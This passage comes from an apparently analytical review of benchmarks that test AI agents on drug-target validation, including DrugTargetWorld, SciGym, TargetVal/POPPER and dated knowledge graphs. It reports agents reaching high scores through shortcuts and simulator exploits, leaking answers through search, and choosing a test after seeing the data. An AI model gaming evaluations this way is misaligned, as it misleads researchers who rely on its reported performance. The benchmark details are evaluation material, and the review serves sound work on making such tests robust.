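The two models spent 93% and 95% of the largest budget, and about half of their experiments tested a causal protein. But their recall stayed about the same because they mostly tested candidates they had already found. In worlds where one variant controls two proteins, they tested the causal one in 14 of the 24 episodes with a budget. No model tested either member of a slow-acting pair, although five knockdowns would have been more than enough to test every protein in a typical submission plus one other.

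Some models ordered experiments but never saw the results. In 16 of the 143 episodes with experiments, the agent ordered one in the same turn as it submitted its answer, which ended the episode. The harness was partly the cause, since its instructions encouraged agents to save a provisional answer and revise it later.

### High scores after correlation screening

In three episodes that Margolis and colleagues examined, the agents named exactly the right proteins and scored 75, with full marks for target identification, confidence and direction. Haiku 4.5 had knockdown results to support its answer. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B had only screened the proteins for correlation with the disease. Both labelled every protein as good for survival without working this out from the data, and GPT-OSS-20B also wrote in the directions in advance.

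These two results probably come from the worlds without ambiguous pairs, where an agent gets full marks for confidence just by naming the right proteins. Both worlds have only two causal proteins, which makes an exact match easier.

The shortcut does not produce a high average over many worlds. When Margolis and colleagues recalculated the scores as if the agents had always written "inhibit" and "good for survival" next to the proteins they nominated, the average for Opus 5 fell from 39.98 to about 16 or 17. A high average across many worlds is therefore much better evidence of sound analysis than a high score in one world.

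### Known causes and faulty software

Simulation software can contain mistakes even when the true causes are known. In the 14 worlds that simulate types of heart disease other than dilated cardiomyopathy, which enlarges the heart, a programming error gave the hearts in follow-up scans the shape seen in dilated cardiomyopathy. These 14 worlds include 9 of the 15 with slow-acting proteins.

Margolis and colleagues disclosed the error and repeated the comparison of the two leading models, excluding every combination of model and world in which an agent had read follow-up scans. Opus 5's lead grew from 4.60 points to 6.28. The excluded results included all six model episodes that scored above 80, so the highest scores are the least certain. The error probably does not explain why agents missed the slow-acting proteins, since agents read follow-up scans in only 39 of 540 episodes.

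Even in the world with no causal proteins, the instructions said that a small number of proteins drive the disease, and agents nominated at least one protein in 16 of 27 episodes. Agents earn 15 points for restraint if they submit no claims in this world, but six of the eight episodes that earned these points ended without a readable submission.

Similar mistakes affected the artificial gene networks. A reviewer noticed that the program counted every healthy trait as a successful repair, so doing nothing could score two thirds. Gogleva and colleagues corrected the repair scores. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduces the networks, warns that later fixes also affect some of its results.

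### Learning the simulator instead of the biology

A more basic objection is that an agent may learn regularities that exist only in the simulator. This has happened before with algorithms that infer causes from data. Suppose A causes B and B causes C, and each variable is the sum of its cause, if any, and independent noise with variance 1. The variances are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order without any causal reasoning.

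Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that this pattern explained the remarkable results of some leading algorithms, and that a simple baseline did equally well. When they put all variables on the same scale, the same algorithms failed.

DrugTargetWorld puts its proteins on the same scale, which removes this clue. But Reisach and colleagues warn that rescaling can leave a usable pattern in how the variables vary together. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) reports that a later method of generating data largely removed a related clue in sparse networks but produced the reverse pattern in denser ones.

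Margolis and colleagues have found two exploits in their simulator. Knocking down any non-causal protein except the surrogate returns exactly zero, which no real experiment would do. An agent could also earn points without causal reasoning by building its disease measure around the reverse-causation protein, which closely follows the hidden severity.

The models were tested in September 2026, before the public release, so they are unlikely to have learned such regularities in training. The risk is greater for future models, because Margolis and colleagues also want developers to train agents on these worlds. An agent trained on thousands of them might learn that every disease has one harmful surrogate, then look for one in real patients even when none exists.

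To address this, the team plans to check future simulated worlds for exploitable clues, review how agents reach their answers, and test the trained agents on real data. One plan is to insert known protein effects into real biobank data, together with proteins known to have no effect, much as the Kepler planet search tested its software by adding artificial signals to real telescope observations. This would keep the noise and odd correlations of real data, while the inserted effects would still be known exactly. *causalAssembly* (2023) takes a similar middle course between simulated and real data, using data from a manufacturing plant.

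A second plan is to ask agents to recover real causal relationships that experiments confirmed only after the models' training cutoff. This would be a more direct test of drug targets, but it would also bring back the uncertain labels that simulation was meant to avoid.

### Only the biases its authors thought of

A simulation can contain only the kinds of misleading evidence that its makers can describe. The nine biases in DrugTargetWorld are textbook cases, and the instructions name five sources of bias in advance. An agent analyzing real data gets no such list. Even if it had learned to detect all nine biases, it could still be misled by one that nobody has described.

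Margolis and colleagues reply that the biases they built in represent recognised ways in which biobank evidence misleads. They accept that they designed the effects and biases themselves, and regard this as unavoidable in any artificial world with known answers. Future versions will add diseases that occur together, more complicated protein effects and subtypes that current guidelines do not recognise. These additions would make the worlds more realistic, but Margolis and colleagues would still have chosen them.

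The objection is a stronger reason to doubt high scores than low ones. An agent that cannot explain reverse causation in a simplified world, after a warning to look for it, is unlikely to do better with real patients. Even so, the simulation itself causes some failures. Each protein has only one variant that serves as a genetic instrument, so an agent cannot check for pleiotropy by comparing estimates from several independent variants, a standard check that real biobanks often allow. The anonymous labels also prevent an agent from using prior knowledge about a protein, as real researchers can.

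### SciGym and published models of cells

SciGym takes its causal structure from published research. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from BioModels, a public collection of mathematical models of processes such as cell signalling and metabolism. They selected 350 peer-reviewed models that a computer can run and tested agents on the 137 with fewer than ten reactions.

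The agent sees all the substances in the model but none of the reactions between them. It can change the starting amount of a substance, and the program then calculates how every amount changes over time. After at most 20 rounds of experiments and analysis, the agent submits its own set of reactions. Duan and colleagues replaced the substances' names with random codes to keep the agent from recognizing them. They also excluded models with built-in rules that could reveal the missing reactions.

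Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of six models released between October 2024 and April 2025. It recovered 32% of the reactions when scored only on the substances each reaction uses up and produces, and 17% when it also had to identify the substances that change a reaction's speed.

In SciGym, Gemini found 35% of the links between a reaction's ingredients and its products, but only 3% of the links between the ingredients and the substances that control the reaction's speed. Finding such a substance takes a targeted experiment, because its amount stays the same throughout the reaction. This weakness matters for drug targets because many of them, such as HMGCR, the target of statins, are enzymes, which speed up a reaction without being used up.

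All six models did better with experiments than without, so they learned something from the data. But their errors grew with the number of reactions. Their proposed systems also became less accurate when Duan and colleagues changed the starting amounts, because the models had partly fitted the experiments they had seen.

SciGym's makers did not invent its biology, but its ground truth is still a simplified model of a cell, so an agent gets credit for matching the model even where the model is wrong. The measurements contain no noise, the agent can see every substance, and there is no deliberately misleading evidence. DrugTargetWorld is therefore much closer to the problem of validating a target, although its causal effects are invented. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) moves further towards real biology by building its simulated laboratory from published experimental measurements, which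 include any errors made in the original experiments.

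## False claims and what a low error rate shows

DrugTargetWorld plants misleading proteins in its simulated patients, so it includes plausible claims that are known for certain to be false. Benchmarks built on real data have to get their false claims another way. The choice of false claims determines what a Type I error rate means, because an agent that rejects every absurd claim may still accept most of the plausible ones.

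### Four sources of negatives

The table ranks four common sources by how strongly they usually tempt an agent to accept the claim, starting with the weakest.

| Source | Example | What might tempt an agent | How certain it is that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled data | "ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2 production", tested on scrambled tables | Chance patterns and its own mistakes | Certain, as far as the scrambled data go |
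| Randomly drawn genes | "OR4F5 regulates interleukin-2 production" (OR4F5 is the gene for a smell receptor) | An occasional chance association | Nearly certain |
| Non-hits | A claim about an immune gene that showed no effect in a T-cell screen | Real links between the gene and the immune system | Fairly certain, but screens miss some true effects |
| Plausible claims that failed | "Blocking BACE1 slows Alzheimer's disease in people with symptoms" | Real associations, and papers that argue for the claim | Depends on why the claim failed |

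The false claims most likely to fool an agent are also the least certain to be false. Scrambling a data table makes a claim false in that data, but it also destroys the real patterns that mislead people. A failed drug target keeps all of those patterns, but its trial may have failed because of the dose or the choice of patients, even if the target was right. A model trained after the failure may also remember the result.

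Randomly drawn genes are nearly as safe a source of negatives as shuffled data. If one gene-disease pair in 200 is causal, as Hingorani and colleagues estimate, only about 0.5% of these negatives are actually positives. But they make an easy test, because an agent can reject many of them just by checking whether the gene is active in the relevant tissue.

Most genes in a screen are non-hits, so a non-hit chosen at random is about as easy to reject as any random gene. Harder negatives have to resemble the hits, for example by being just as active in T cells. Benchmark makers also need to know whether the screen showed that a non-hit has little effect or measured too few cells to tell. *S1Pert* (2026), a method for predicting how changing one gene affects the activity of others, separates these two cases with an equivalence test. It labels a gene "unchanged" only if the data rule out a change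 larger than a set margin, and it marks unresolved cases as inconclusive. The same rule would give a validation benchmark fewer but more reliable negatives.

Close relatives of a true target can also be hard negatives. *CASCADE* (2026) used data from patients' tumours to check predictions about what a gene does to other genes. In breast cancer, the predictions held up for CCND1 and CCND3 but not for their relative CCND2. For CCND2, 19 of 50 checks (38.0%) agreed with the patient data, fewer than the 43.4% expected by chance. An agent that assumed related genes behave alike would have accepted all three. But only 16 tumours had extra copies of CCND2, which may have been too few to show a real effect.

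### How TargetVal makes true and false claims

TargetVal gets its false claims from shuffled data, the source least likely to tempt an agent into accepting them. Huang and colleagues released it in February 2025 together with POPPER, the agent system that tested the ZAP70 claim. It supplies 22 tables with about 85 million records from sources such as GTEx (gene activity in human tissues), the GWAS Catalog (links between DNA variants and traits) and BioGRID (interactions between genes or proteins).

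Every claim has the form "gene A regulates phenotype B", where the phenotype is the production of either interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma, two proteins that T cells release. The benchmark has 20 positives, which Huang and colleagues chose using a genome-wide CRISPR screen. *POPPER* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the documentation for the system's software, shows how the package stores one claim. The entry for VAV1 contains the sentence to test, a score of 2.916 and the label "true", which does not record how strong the effect was.

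The 50 negatives come from shuffling the columns of the tables. Suppose a table gives ZAP70 an activity of 60 in blood and 2 in the liver. After the shuffle, those numbers may belong to other genes in other tissues, and ZAP70 has a random set of values. A claim that is true in real cells therefore becomes false in the data. Labeling the claim requires no knowledge of the biology, and an agent that accepts it from memory gets it wrong.

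POPPER tests a claim in up to five rounds. In each round, one agent proposes a sub-claim to test. A relevance check scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1.0 and discards it if the score is too low. Otherwise, another agent runs the test.

### Turning p-values into e-values

POPPER tests a claim up to five times. If it accepted the claim as soon as one p-value fell below 0.1, and the tests were independent, a false claim would pass 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. Human researchers make the same mistake. *Game Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime Valid Inference SAVI* cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

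POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied across rounds:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1.

The logs that Huang and colleagues published are consistent with κ = 0.5, which simplifies the formula for the e-value to e = 0.5 / √p. With this formula, p = 1 gives e = 0.5, p = 0.25 gives e = 1, p = 0.01 gives e = 5 and p = 0.0025 gives e = 10. A p-value below 0.25 therefore adds to the evidence for the claim, and one above 0.25 reduces it.

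The formula works because of how p-values are distributed when there is no effect to find. In the standard case, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average e-value is the integral of κ × p^(κ − 1) from 0 to 1, which is exactly 1. Testing a false claim is therefore like playing a fair game of chance. A gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything each round will have £1 on average, however many rounds they play. Their chance of ever reaching £10 is at most one in ten, since otherwise the average would be above £1.

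POPPER uses the same logic. It multiplies the e-values and accepts the claim once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest Type I error rate the user will tolerate. This keeps the Type I error rate at or below α no matter when the agent stops, provided that the p-values are valid. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the threshold was 10.

Huang and colleagues printed the p-values and running totals for ZAP70. The e-values below are recalculated from the rounded p-values.

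| Round | Test | p-value | E-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of the pathway genes? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway? | No result | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Do rare variants in ZAP70 affect related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.7 |

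The printed total is 30.78, and the small difference comes from rounding. This total can be reached only by counting the failed third round as a factor of 0.5. Without that round, the total would be about 61.5.

The paper's description of the method leaves failed tests out. In the log for another gene, LCP2, however, the agent wrongly concluded that the gene was missing from a table and entered a p-value of 1 as the "default when test cannot be performed", which halved the product. Entering 1 is the safer rule, because if tests tend to fail when the evidence is weak, leaving them out would bias the product upwards. The verdict on ZAP70 is the same under either rule.

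### The results from early 2025

The table shows average results on the interleukin-2 claims.

| System | Model | Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 34.0% | 89.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 26.4% | 80.0% |
| ReAct, a general agent | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
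| CodeGen, a general code-writing system | o1 | 1.3% | 25.0% |
| POPPER | o1 | 3.1% | 33.6% |
| POPPER | GPT-4o | 9.6% | 38.5% |
| POPPER | Llama 3.3 70B | 11.6% | 51.5% |
| POPPER | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 78.0% | 83.5% |

With Claude Sonnet 3.5, POPPER kept its error rate below the 10% target and accepted more than half of the true claims. The results for interferon-gamma were similar, with an error rate of 8.5% and 59.1% of true claims accepted. ReAct's error rate was zero because it rejected nearly every claim.

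Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes that the tests are independent and does not account for stopping early, so its higher error rate is expected.

The e-value formula can do little to keep out false claims if the tests are weak. With Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78.0% of false claims, nearly as high a rate as the 83.5% for true claims. The threshold and formula were the same as for the other models, but the tests that Haiku designed and ran were weak.

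Huang and colleagues also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians. Each expert did two of the interleukin-2 tasks, for a total of 18. Nine of the hypotheses were true and nine were false. POPPER's error rate and power were close to the experts'. It finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

The study is too small to show that POPPER and the experts are equally good. With nine false claims on each side, if one side accepted none, the other would have had to accept at least five for a standard test at the 5% level to detect a difference. The group of experts was also mixed, with two of the nine describing themselves as beginners in statistical testing. The speed difference is much clearer, and it matters to anyone with hundreds of claims to test.

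Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, and no later paper appears to report TargetVal scores for the newer models. Later work has reused parts of the project. *PRINCIPIA* used interferon-gamma data from a T-cell screen, but its agent searched for genes with strong effects and did not have to reject any claims. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential tests based on e-values to a different problem, judging the work of other agents. The TargetVal figures therefore describe early-2025 systems, and current agents may do much better or fail in different ways.

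### Real associations that are not causes

POPPER's error rate of 8.2% on shuffled data shows that it rarely finds a pattern when shuffling has removed the real ones. This check is necessary, and Claude Haiku 3.5 failed it. But a company testing a target hypothesis works with real data, which contain many associations unrelated to the claim.

POPPER's guarantee assumes that if the main claim is false, every sub-claim the agent tests is also false. If this assumption fails, a sub-claim can pass because it is true for some other reason, even though the main claim is false.

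The run on LCP2 shows how easily this assumption fails. After three rounds, POPPER had a product of 0.41. In the fourth, it tested whether LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere. The p-value was 0.00008, which raised the product to 22.7, and POPPER accepted the claim, a verdict the benchmark counts as correct.

The same test would give the wrong verdict for CD19. This gene is far more active in immune tissues than in most others because it makes a protein found on B cells, another type of white blood cell. But T cells, which make most of the body's interleukin-2, do not normally use CD19. The main claim "CD19 regulates interleukin-2 production" is therefore almost certainly false, although the sub-claim about immune tissues is true.

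CD19 would probably pass easily. The agent compared three immune tissues with 51 others. Any gene that is most active in those three gets a p-value of 1 in 24,804, because there are 24,804 ways to choose three tissues from 54. The e-value is then 79, which is enough to accept the claim after a single test.

The relevance check flagged the problem that LCP2 could be active in these cells without regulating interleukin-2, but still scored the test 0.8 and passed it. For RAB39A, POPPER's test-design agent rejected the same kind of test for this reason. The relevance check was also inconsistent about another type of test. For GRAP2, it discarded a comparison with the activity of interleukin-2 pathway genes, although a similar comparison had counted as evidence for ZAP70.

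Shuffled data cannot expose this weakness. Once the activity values are shuffled, CD19 no longer stands out in immune tissues, so the sub-claim is false as well. A badly chosen test then no longer misleads the agent, but the agent still gets credit for avoiding the error.

### One correlation counted several times

The GRAP2 run gives an idea of how many such traps the real data contain. POPPER accepted the claim that GRAP2 regulates interleukin-2 after four tests, all on the same table of gene activity in human tissues:

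| Round | Test | p-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does GRAP2's activity correlate with that of the interleukin-2 gene? | 0.031 | 2.84 |
| 2 | Are the two genes active in the same tissues? | 0.183 | 3.32 |
| 3 | Does the correlation remain after adjusting for a gene that is active everywhere? | 0.028 | 9.91 |
| 4 | Is the correlation stronger than for 500 random genes? | 0.056 | 20.94 |

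No single result passed the threshold. The four tests mostly measured the same correlation in slightly different ways, and POPPER multiplied the results as if each had added new evidence. The guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given the data the agent has already used, which is very unlikely when the tests overlap this much. Averaging e-values is safer for overlapping tests if the tests are chosen in advance, and the average of these four is only 2.3.

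The fourth test should have made the agent more cautious. In that test, 5.6% of random genes correlated with interleukin-2 at least as strongly as GRAP2 did. The table covers 18,639 genes, so about 1,000 of them would correlate that strongly. Some may regulate interleukin-2, but many are probably just active in the same tissues. Yet this result more than doubled the product and pushed it past the threshold.

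The benchmark counts the GRAP2 claim as true, so POPPER got credit for accepting it. Huang and colleagues based their positives on a genome-wide screen. Genes that had no effect in that screen, but whose correlation is as strong as GRAP2's, would make excellent negatives. If POPPER accepted most of them too, its acceptance of the GRAP2 claim would be very weak evidence that the claim is true.

Models seldom fell for the confounding proteins planted in DrugTargetWorld, but the instructions there had warned them which kinds of bias to expect.

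### Patterns that survive a shuffle

Shuffling does not remove every trap either. Some of TargetVal's tables contain finished results instead of raw measurements. One table lists variants that affect a gene's activity, each with a score for the strength of the statistical evidence. A score stays just as significant when it is moved to another gene, so an agent that only reads off the score can find a tiny p-value for almost any gene in the table.

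This resembles what happened with RAB39A. The agent used the smallest of four variants' p-values, about 3 in 10 trillion, which raised the product to about a million. Huang and colleagues describe the shuffle only as "column-wise". The four rows still share a gene identifier and cell type, so either these columns moved together or this table was not shuffled.

These leftover patterns may also explain why the error rate rose from 8.2% to 34.0% without the relevance check. If the shuffled tables contained no patterns, an irrelevant test would be no more likely to succeed than a relevant one. The irrelevant tests may also have had more coding errors. Either way, POPPER's low error rate depended partly on a language model's judgement of which tests were relevant, and the e-value formula cannot guarantee that this judgement is correct.

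Three of the paper's authors checked this judgement by rating 90 proposed tests themselves. They considered 77% strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the automatic check. The automatic check was therefore somewhat lenient, but it was still useful, since its ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with theirs.

### Invalid p-values

Even a relevant test can produce an invalid p-value. Huang and colleagues used o1 to classify 128 runs that ended in the wrong verdict. The most common problem, in 35.9% of these runs, was misinterpreting a p-value, for example by ignoring the test's assumptions. Another 28.1% involved tests that could not settle the claim, and 17.2% involved sub-claims that could be true even if the main claim was false. Only one run contained invented data or results.

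The same analysis found no p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result), but the LCP2 run comes close. The agent printed the gene's activity in all 54 tissues, sorted from highest to lowest, and only then decided which to count as immune. It sensibly chose blood, spleen and a line of white blood cells, but a valid test requires making that choice before seeing the values.

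Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks that each give an agent a scientific question and a real data set. The agent chooses a statistical test and reports a p-value and a conclusion. In one example, GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in the data but still used linear regression, which led to a false discovery. POPPER has to assume that the agent's p-values are valid. P-Bench tests this directly because it scores the p-value as well as the conclusion.

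Fa and Culjak (2026) show in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* how much the choice of analysis can matter. They gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855.

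The two results conflict less than these p-values suggest. The first agent estimated that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D. The second agent's 95% confidence interval, on the same scale, runs from −0.050 to 0.060, which includes that estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small association. Still, a benchmark that scored only the verdicts would record one acceptance and one rejection from the same data.

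Fa and Culjak praise POPPER for trying to refute claims, but object that its "experiments" only reanalyse existing databases. In their view, an agent needs new experiments to rule out rival explanations. The objection is strong for tests like the one on immune tissues, because further analysis of the same table cannot show whether LCP2 controls interleukin-2 or is just active in the same tissues. It is weaker for the rare variants in ZAP70, because inherited variants can give some evidence about causes.

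### How many accepted claims are true

Even if POPPER's error rate on real false claims were also 8.2%, its precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) would depend heavily on how many of the claims it tested were true.

POPPER accepts 58.0% of true claims and 8.2% of false ones, so an acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about seven. If one claim in ten is true, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 7:9, which means an accepted claim is still more likely to be false than true. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims as the share of true claims varies.

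| Share of claims that are true | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 290 | 41 | 88% |
| 29%, as in TargetVal | 166 | 59 | 74% |
| 10% | 58 | 74 | 44% |
| 0.5%, as among all gene-disease pairs | 3 | 82 | 3% |

TargetVal's 29% comes from its choice of 20 positives and 50 negatives, and nothing suggests that a drug company's candidates would have the same mix. Huang and colleagues built POPPER partly because language models can now generate far more hypotheses than anyone could check, many of them likely to be false. For a list of such hypotheses, 44% is probably a better guide than 74%, and even 44% may be optimistic.

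Huang and colleagues acknowledge that if 90% of claims are false and the error rate is 5%, more than 30% of the accepted claims could be false. This figure assumes that the system accepts every true claim. With POPPER's actual power of 58.0%, the share would be 44%.

Ranking systems by precision can also change which one looks best. Among the methods that kept the error rate under control, Huang and colleagues favour POPPER because it has the highest power. But CodeGen with o1 accepted 25.0% of true claims and only 1.3% of false ones. If one claim in ten is true, its precision would be 68%, compared with 44% for POPPER. A company that can pursue only a few targets might prefer CodeGen, while a team more concerned about missing a good target would do better with POPPER. The 1.3% is very uncertain because it comes from only about three wrong acceptances across five runs of 50 negatives.

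These calculations all use error rates from shuffled data. If POPPER wrongly accepted 30% of the false claims in a real project, its precision would drop to 18% when one claim in ten is true. To reach 80% precision with the same power, it could wrongly accept only about 1.6% of false claims. At that rate, it would wrongly accept fewer than one of TargetVal's 50 negatives on average, so a single run of the benchmark could not confirm the rate.

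## Keeping later evidence out of the agent's reach

An error rate measures an agent's judgement only if the agent had to work out the verdicts itself. Benchmark makers try to ensure this by holding data out. Leaving the label out of the prompt and the training data is enough for a model that reads only its prompt, but an agent with search tools can find the label elsewhere. For example, an agent asked whether blocking BACE1 slows Alzheimer's disease can learn from trial registers, review articles and drug databases that BACE1 inhibitors failed, even if the answer has been deleted from the task file.

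A claim is held out only if the agent can't reach anything that states or reveals the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage through search. In the mildest, the agent's search returns a link that contains the benchmark's name or a question number. In the next, the agent finds the article the question was based on. In the worst, it finds a page with both the question and the answer. For target hypotheses, finding the source article can be as bad as finding the answer, because the article normally reports whether the experiment worked.

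### Four dates on one timeline

Benchmark makers cannot find and block every page that contains an answer. They can instead choose claims whose answers did not exist before a certain date, and give the agent only older material. To do this, they have to keep four dates apart:

- The date of the claim is the moment from which the agent has to judge it, such as the day a company decides whether to start a trial.
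- The date of the evidence is when each study or record became available.
- The date of the outcome is when the event that supplies the ground truth became public.
- The training cutoff is the date after which events are absent from the model's training data.

The timeline below is for an invented gene, ZKD4, and the claim that blocking it slows scarring of the lungs.

| When | What happens | Type of date |
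|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A genetic study links variants in ZKD4 to lung scarring. | Evidence |
| March 2022 | A laboratory reports that mice without the gene scar less. | Evidence |
| December 2022 | A company considers testing a drug against ZKD4. | Claim |
| May 2023 | The first trial in patients begins. | Evidence, too late to use |
| December 2023 | The training data of model A end. | Training cutoff |
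| September 2025 | The trial shows that the drug slows scarring. | Outcome |
| January 2026 | The training data of model B end. | Training cutoff |

A fair test gives the agent the studies from 2019 and 2022 and nothing later. Even the start of the trial is a hint, because it shows that a company with its own data found the claim convincing. Model A's training data cannot include the trial's result, but model B's may, and restricting model B's tools would not remove what it learned in training. If the benchmark instead asks whether ZKD4 will enter a trial, the outcome is known earlier, in May 2023, and model A's training data may include it too.

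It can be hard to establish when a trial's results first became public. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *CT Open* that official registers can post results years after they first appear elsewhere. When they checked 50 supposedly unreported trials by hand, they found that one lead investigator had already shared a blurry LinkedIn photo of a conference poster that apparently showed partial results.

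### A graph that can be rewound

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things such as genes, diseases and drugs. Most biomedical graphs show only what their sources contained at the last build. *THBKG* (Siu, Mudaliar and Cabrera, 2026) describes one that can also be queried as it stood in an earlier year. It has 110,396 entries and 11.1 million links, and nearly all the links carry a year. An "as-of" query for a given year returns only the links dated before it. For ZKD4, a query for 2023 would return the genetic and mouse studies but not the trial. The graph stores a trial's start and outcome as separate links, so a query for 2025 would show the trial without its result.

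Rewinding the graph changes the mix of evidence as well as the amount. Between 2005 and 2025, the number of genetic and causal links grew from about 20,000 to 1.76 million, while the number of experimental and functional links only a little more than doubled. An agent that judged a 2005 decision with today's graph would have genetic support that nobody had at the time.

In the accompanying benchmark, models predict whether target-disease pairs entering phase II will reach phase III within three years. At the time of the decision, 72.8% of the 7,193 test pairs had no direct evidence linking target and disease, apart from the trial itself. Models trained on the graph could still use indirect links. For the gene IL17F and psoriatic arthritis, for example, one such link went through an earlier trial of the same target in psoriasis, a related disease.

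The strongest models' ten highest-ranked pairs in each therapeutic area advanced at 4.3 to 4.5 times the rate of the rest, compared with 2.65 times for an earlier statistical model. Performance over the whole list was much weaker, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.62 across all the graph models. The strongest models also showed no clear advantage on the 170 pairs whose target had never been in phase II for any disease. These pairs matter most for new targets, but there are too few to be conclusive.

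Some of the graph's dates record when a database added the evidence instead of when scientists published it. The amount of pathway evidence jumps in 2018 and 2021 because of bulk imports. A study published in 2016 and imported in 2018 would be missing from a query for 2017, which makes the test harder than it should be but does not leak the answer. Companies also decide partly on private data, so a pair with no public support may have had strong private evidence.

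### What six models gained from hindsight

Most of the same team then used the graph to measure how much later evidence can inflate a score. In their November 2026 study, Siu and colleagues wrote 1,373 queries, each naming a disease and a year from 2021 to 2026. The positives were the 6,394 targets that entered their first trial for the disease in that year, and each positive came with ten negatives. They asked the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether each candidate would enter its first trial for the disease that year, and ranked the candidates by the probability it gave to "Yes".

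Each of the six open models worked under three conditions:

1. With no retrieval, it saw only descriptions of the target and the disease.
2. With the dated graph, it also saw up to eight chains of links between the two, taken from the graph as it stood at the end of the previous year.
3. With the newest graph, it saw chains from the latest version, including links added after the decision.

The baseline for comparison, called trial history, uses no model. It ranks candidates by the number of diseases in the same therapeutic area for which companies had already tested the target. The table gives each model's AUROC for the years after its training cutoff, and the baseline's AUROC for all years.

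| Model | No retrieval | Dated graph | Newest graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.727 | 0.731 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.741 | 0.749 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.737 | 0.721 | 0.800 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.942 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.719 | 0.728 | 0.943 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.749 | 0.743 | 0.851 |
| Trial history | 0.754 | | |

Without retrieval, the models ranked targets with an AUROC near 0.75, which is better than guessing but about the same as counting past trials. Companies often return to familiar targets, and the models had probably learned which targets they favour.

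The dated graph slightly improved the AUROC of four models in the years before their training cutoffs, but it made no significant difference to any of them after the cutoffs.

The newest graph raised all six scores because it usually contained the answer. For most positives, but almost no negatives, the chains included a direct link showing the target in a trial for that disease, registered after the decision. In the ZKD4 example, the model would be predicting whether a trial will begin in 2023 while looking at a record of that trial. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.943 and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.800 when given the same chains, so this condition partly measured how well a model used an answer it already had. The newest graph also included evidence scores that were hidden in the dated one, which may account for a little of the gain.

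Genetic evidence ranked the candidates no better than chance (0.507), because only 0.9% of the positives had a recorded genetic link to the disease by the time of the decision. This result does not contradict the finding that genetic support makes success more likely, since entering a trial and succeeding in one are different outcomes.

Siu and colleagues' study is limited to models with at most 70 billion parameters, none of them frontier or reasoning models. Each model gave a one-word answer without reasoning first, and could not run an analysis or follow up a lead. An agent that could analyse the underlying data might gain more from dated evidence than these models did from eight chains of links. Stronger models may also have memorised more. In Siu's study, the AUROC without retrieval hardly changed after the training cutoffs, whereas all four models in Fezzi's study did worse on cancer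 trials that ended after GPT-5.5's cutoff.

### Negatives chosen without hindsight

Later information can also get in through the choice of negatives. Siu and colleagues drew theirs from targets that, by the end of the query year, companies had tested for another disease in the same therapeutic area but not for the disease in question. They call these time-aware negatives because the choice uses no information from after that year. For example, ZKD4, which enters its first lung-scarring trial in 2023, could be a negative in a query for 2022 if a company had already tested it for another lung disease.

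An earlier version of the study mistakenly left out every target that entered a later trial for any disease, although nobody could have known about those trials at the time of the query. This rule removed the targets that were about to attract interest, which are the hardest to reject. It also made early queries easier than recent ones, because it removed more of these targets from a 2021 query, which had several years of later trials, than from a 2025 query, which had almost none.

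This led the earlier version to report a false finding that the models' forecasts became worse over time, which looked like knowledge going out of date. A ranking that used no model also became worse, so the benchmark could have been the cause. With time-aware negatives, one measure of the models' performance still falls slightly, but the decline relative to trial history is not significant. The main result, that the newest graph reveals the answer, did not change.

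A validation benchmark cannot simply copy the rule, because later evidence can show that a claim was already true. "Enters a first trial in 2022" is false of ZKD4 even if a trial begins a year later, but "blocking ZKD4 slows lung scarring" was already true in 2022. The benchmark's makers should therefore use everything known today to decide which claims are false, then choose among those claims using only what people knew at the time, for example by picking genes with as much evidence behind them in 2022 as the true targets had.

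### Search before and after the cutoff

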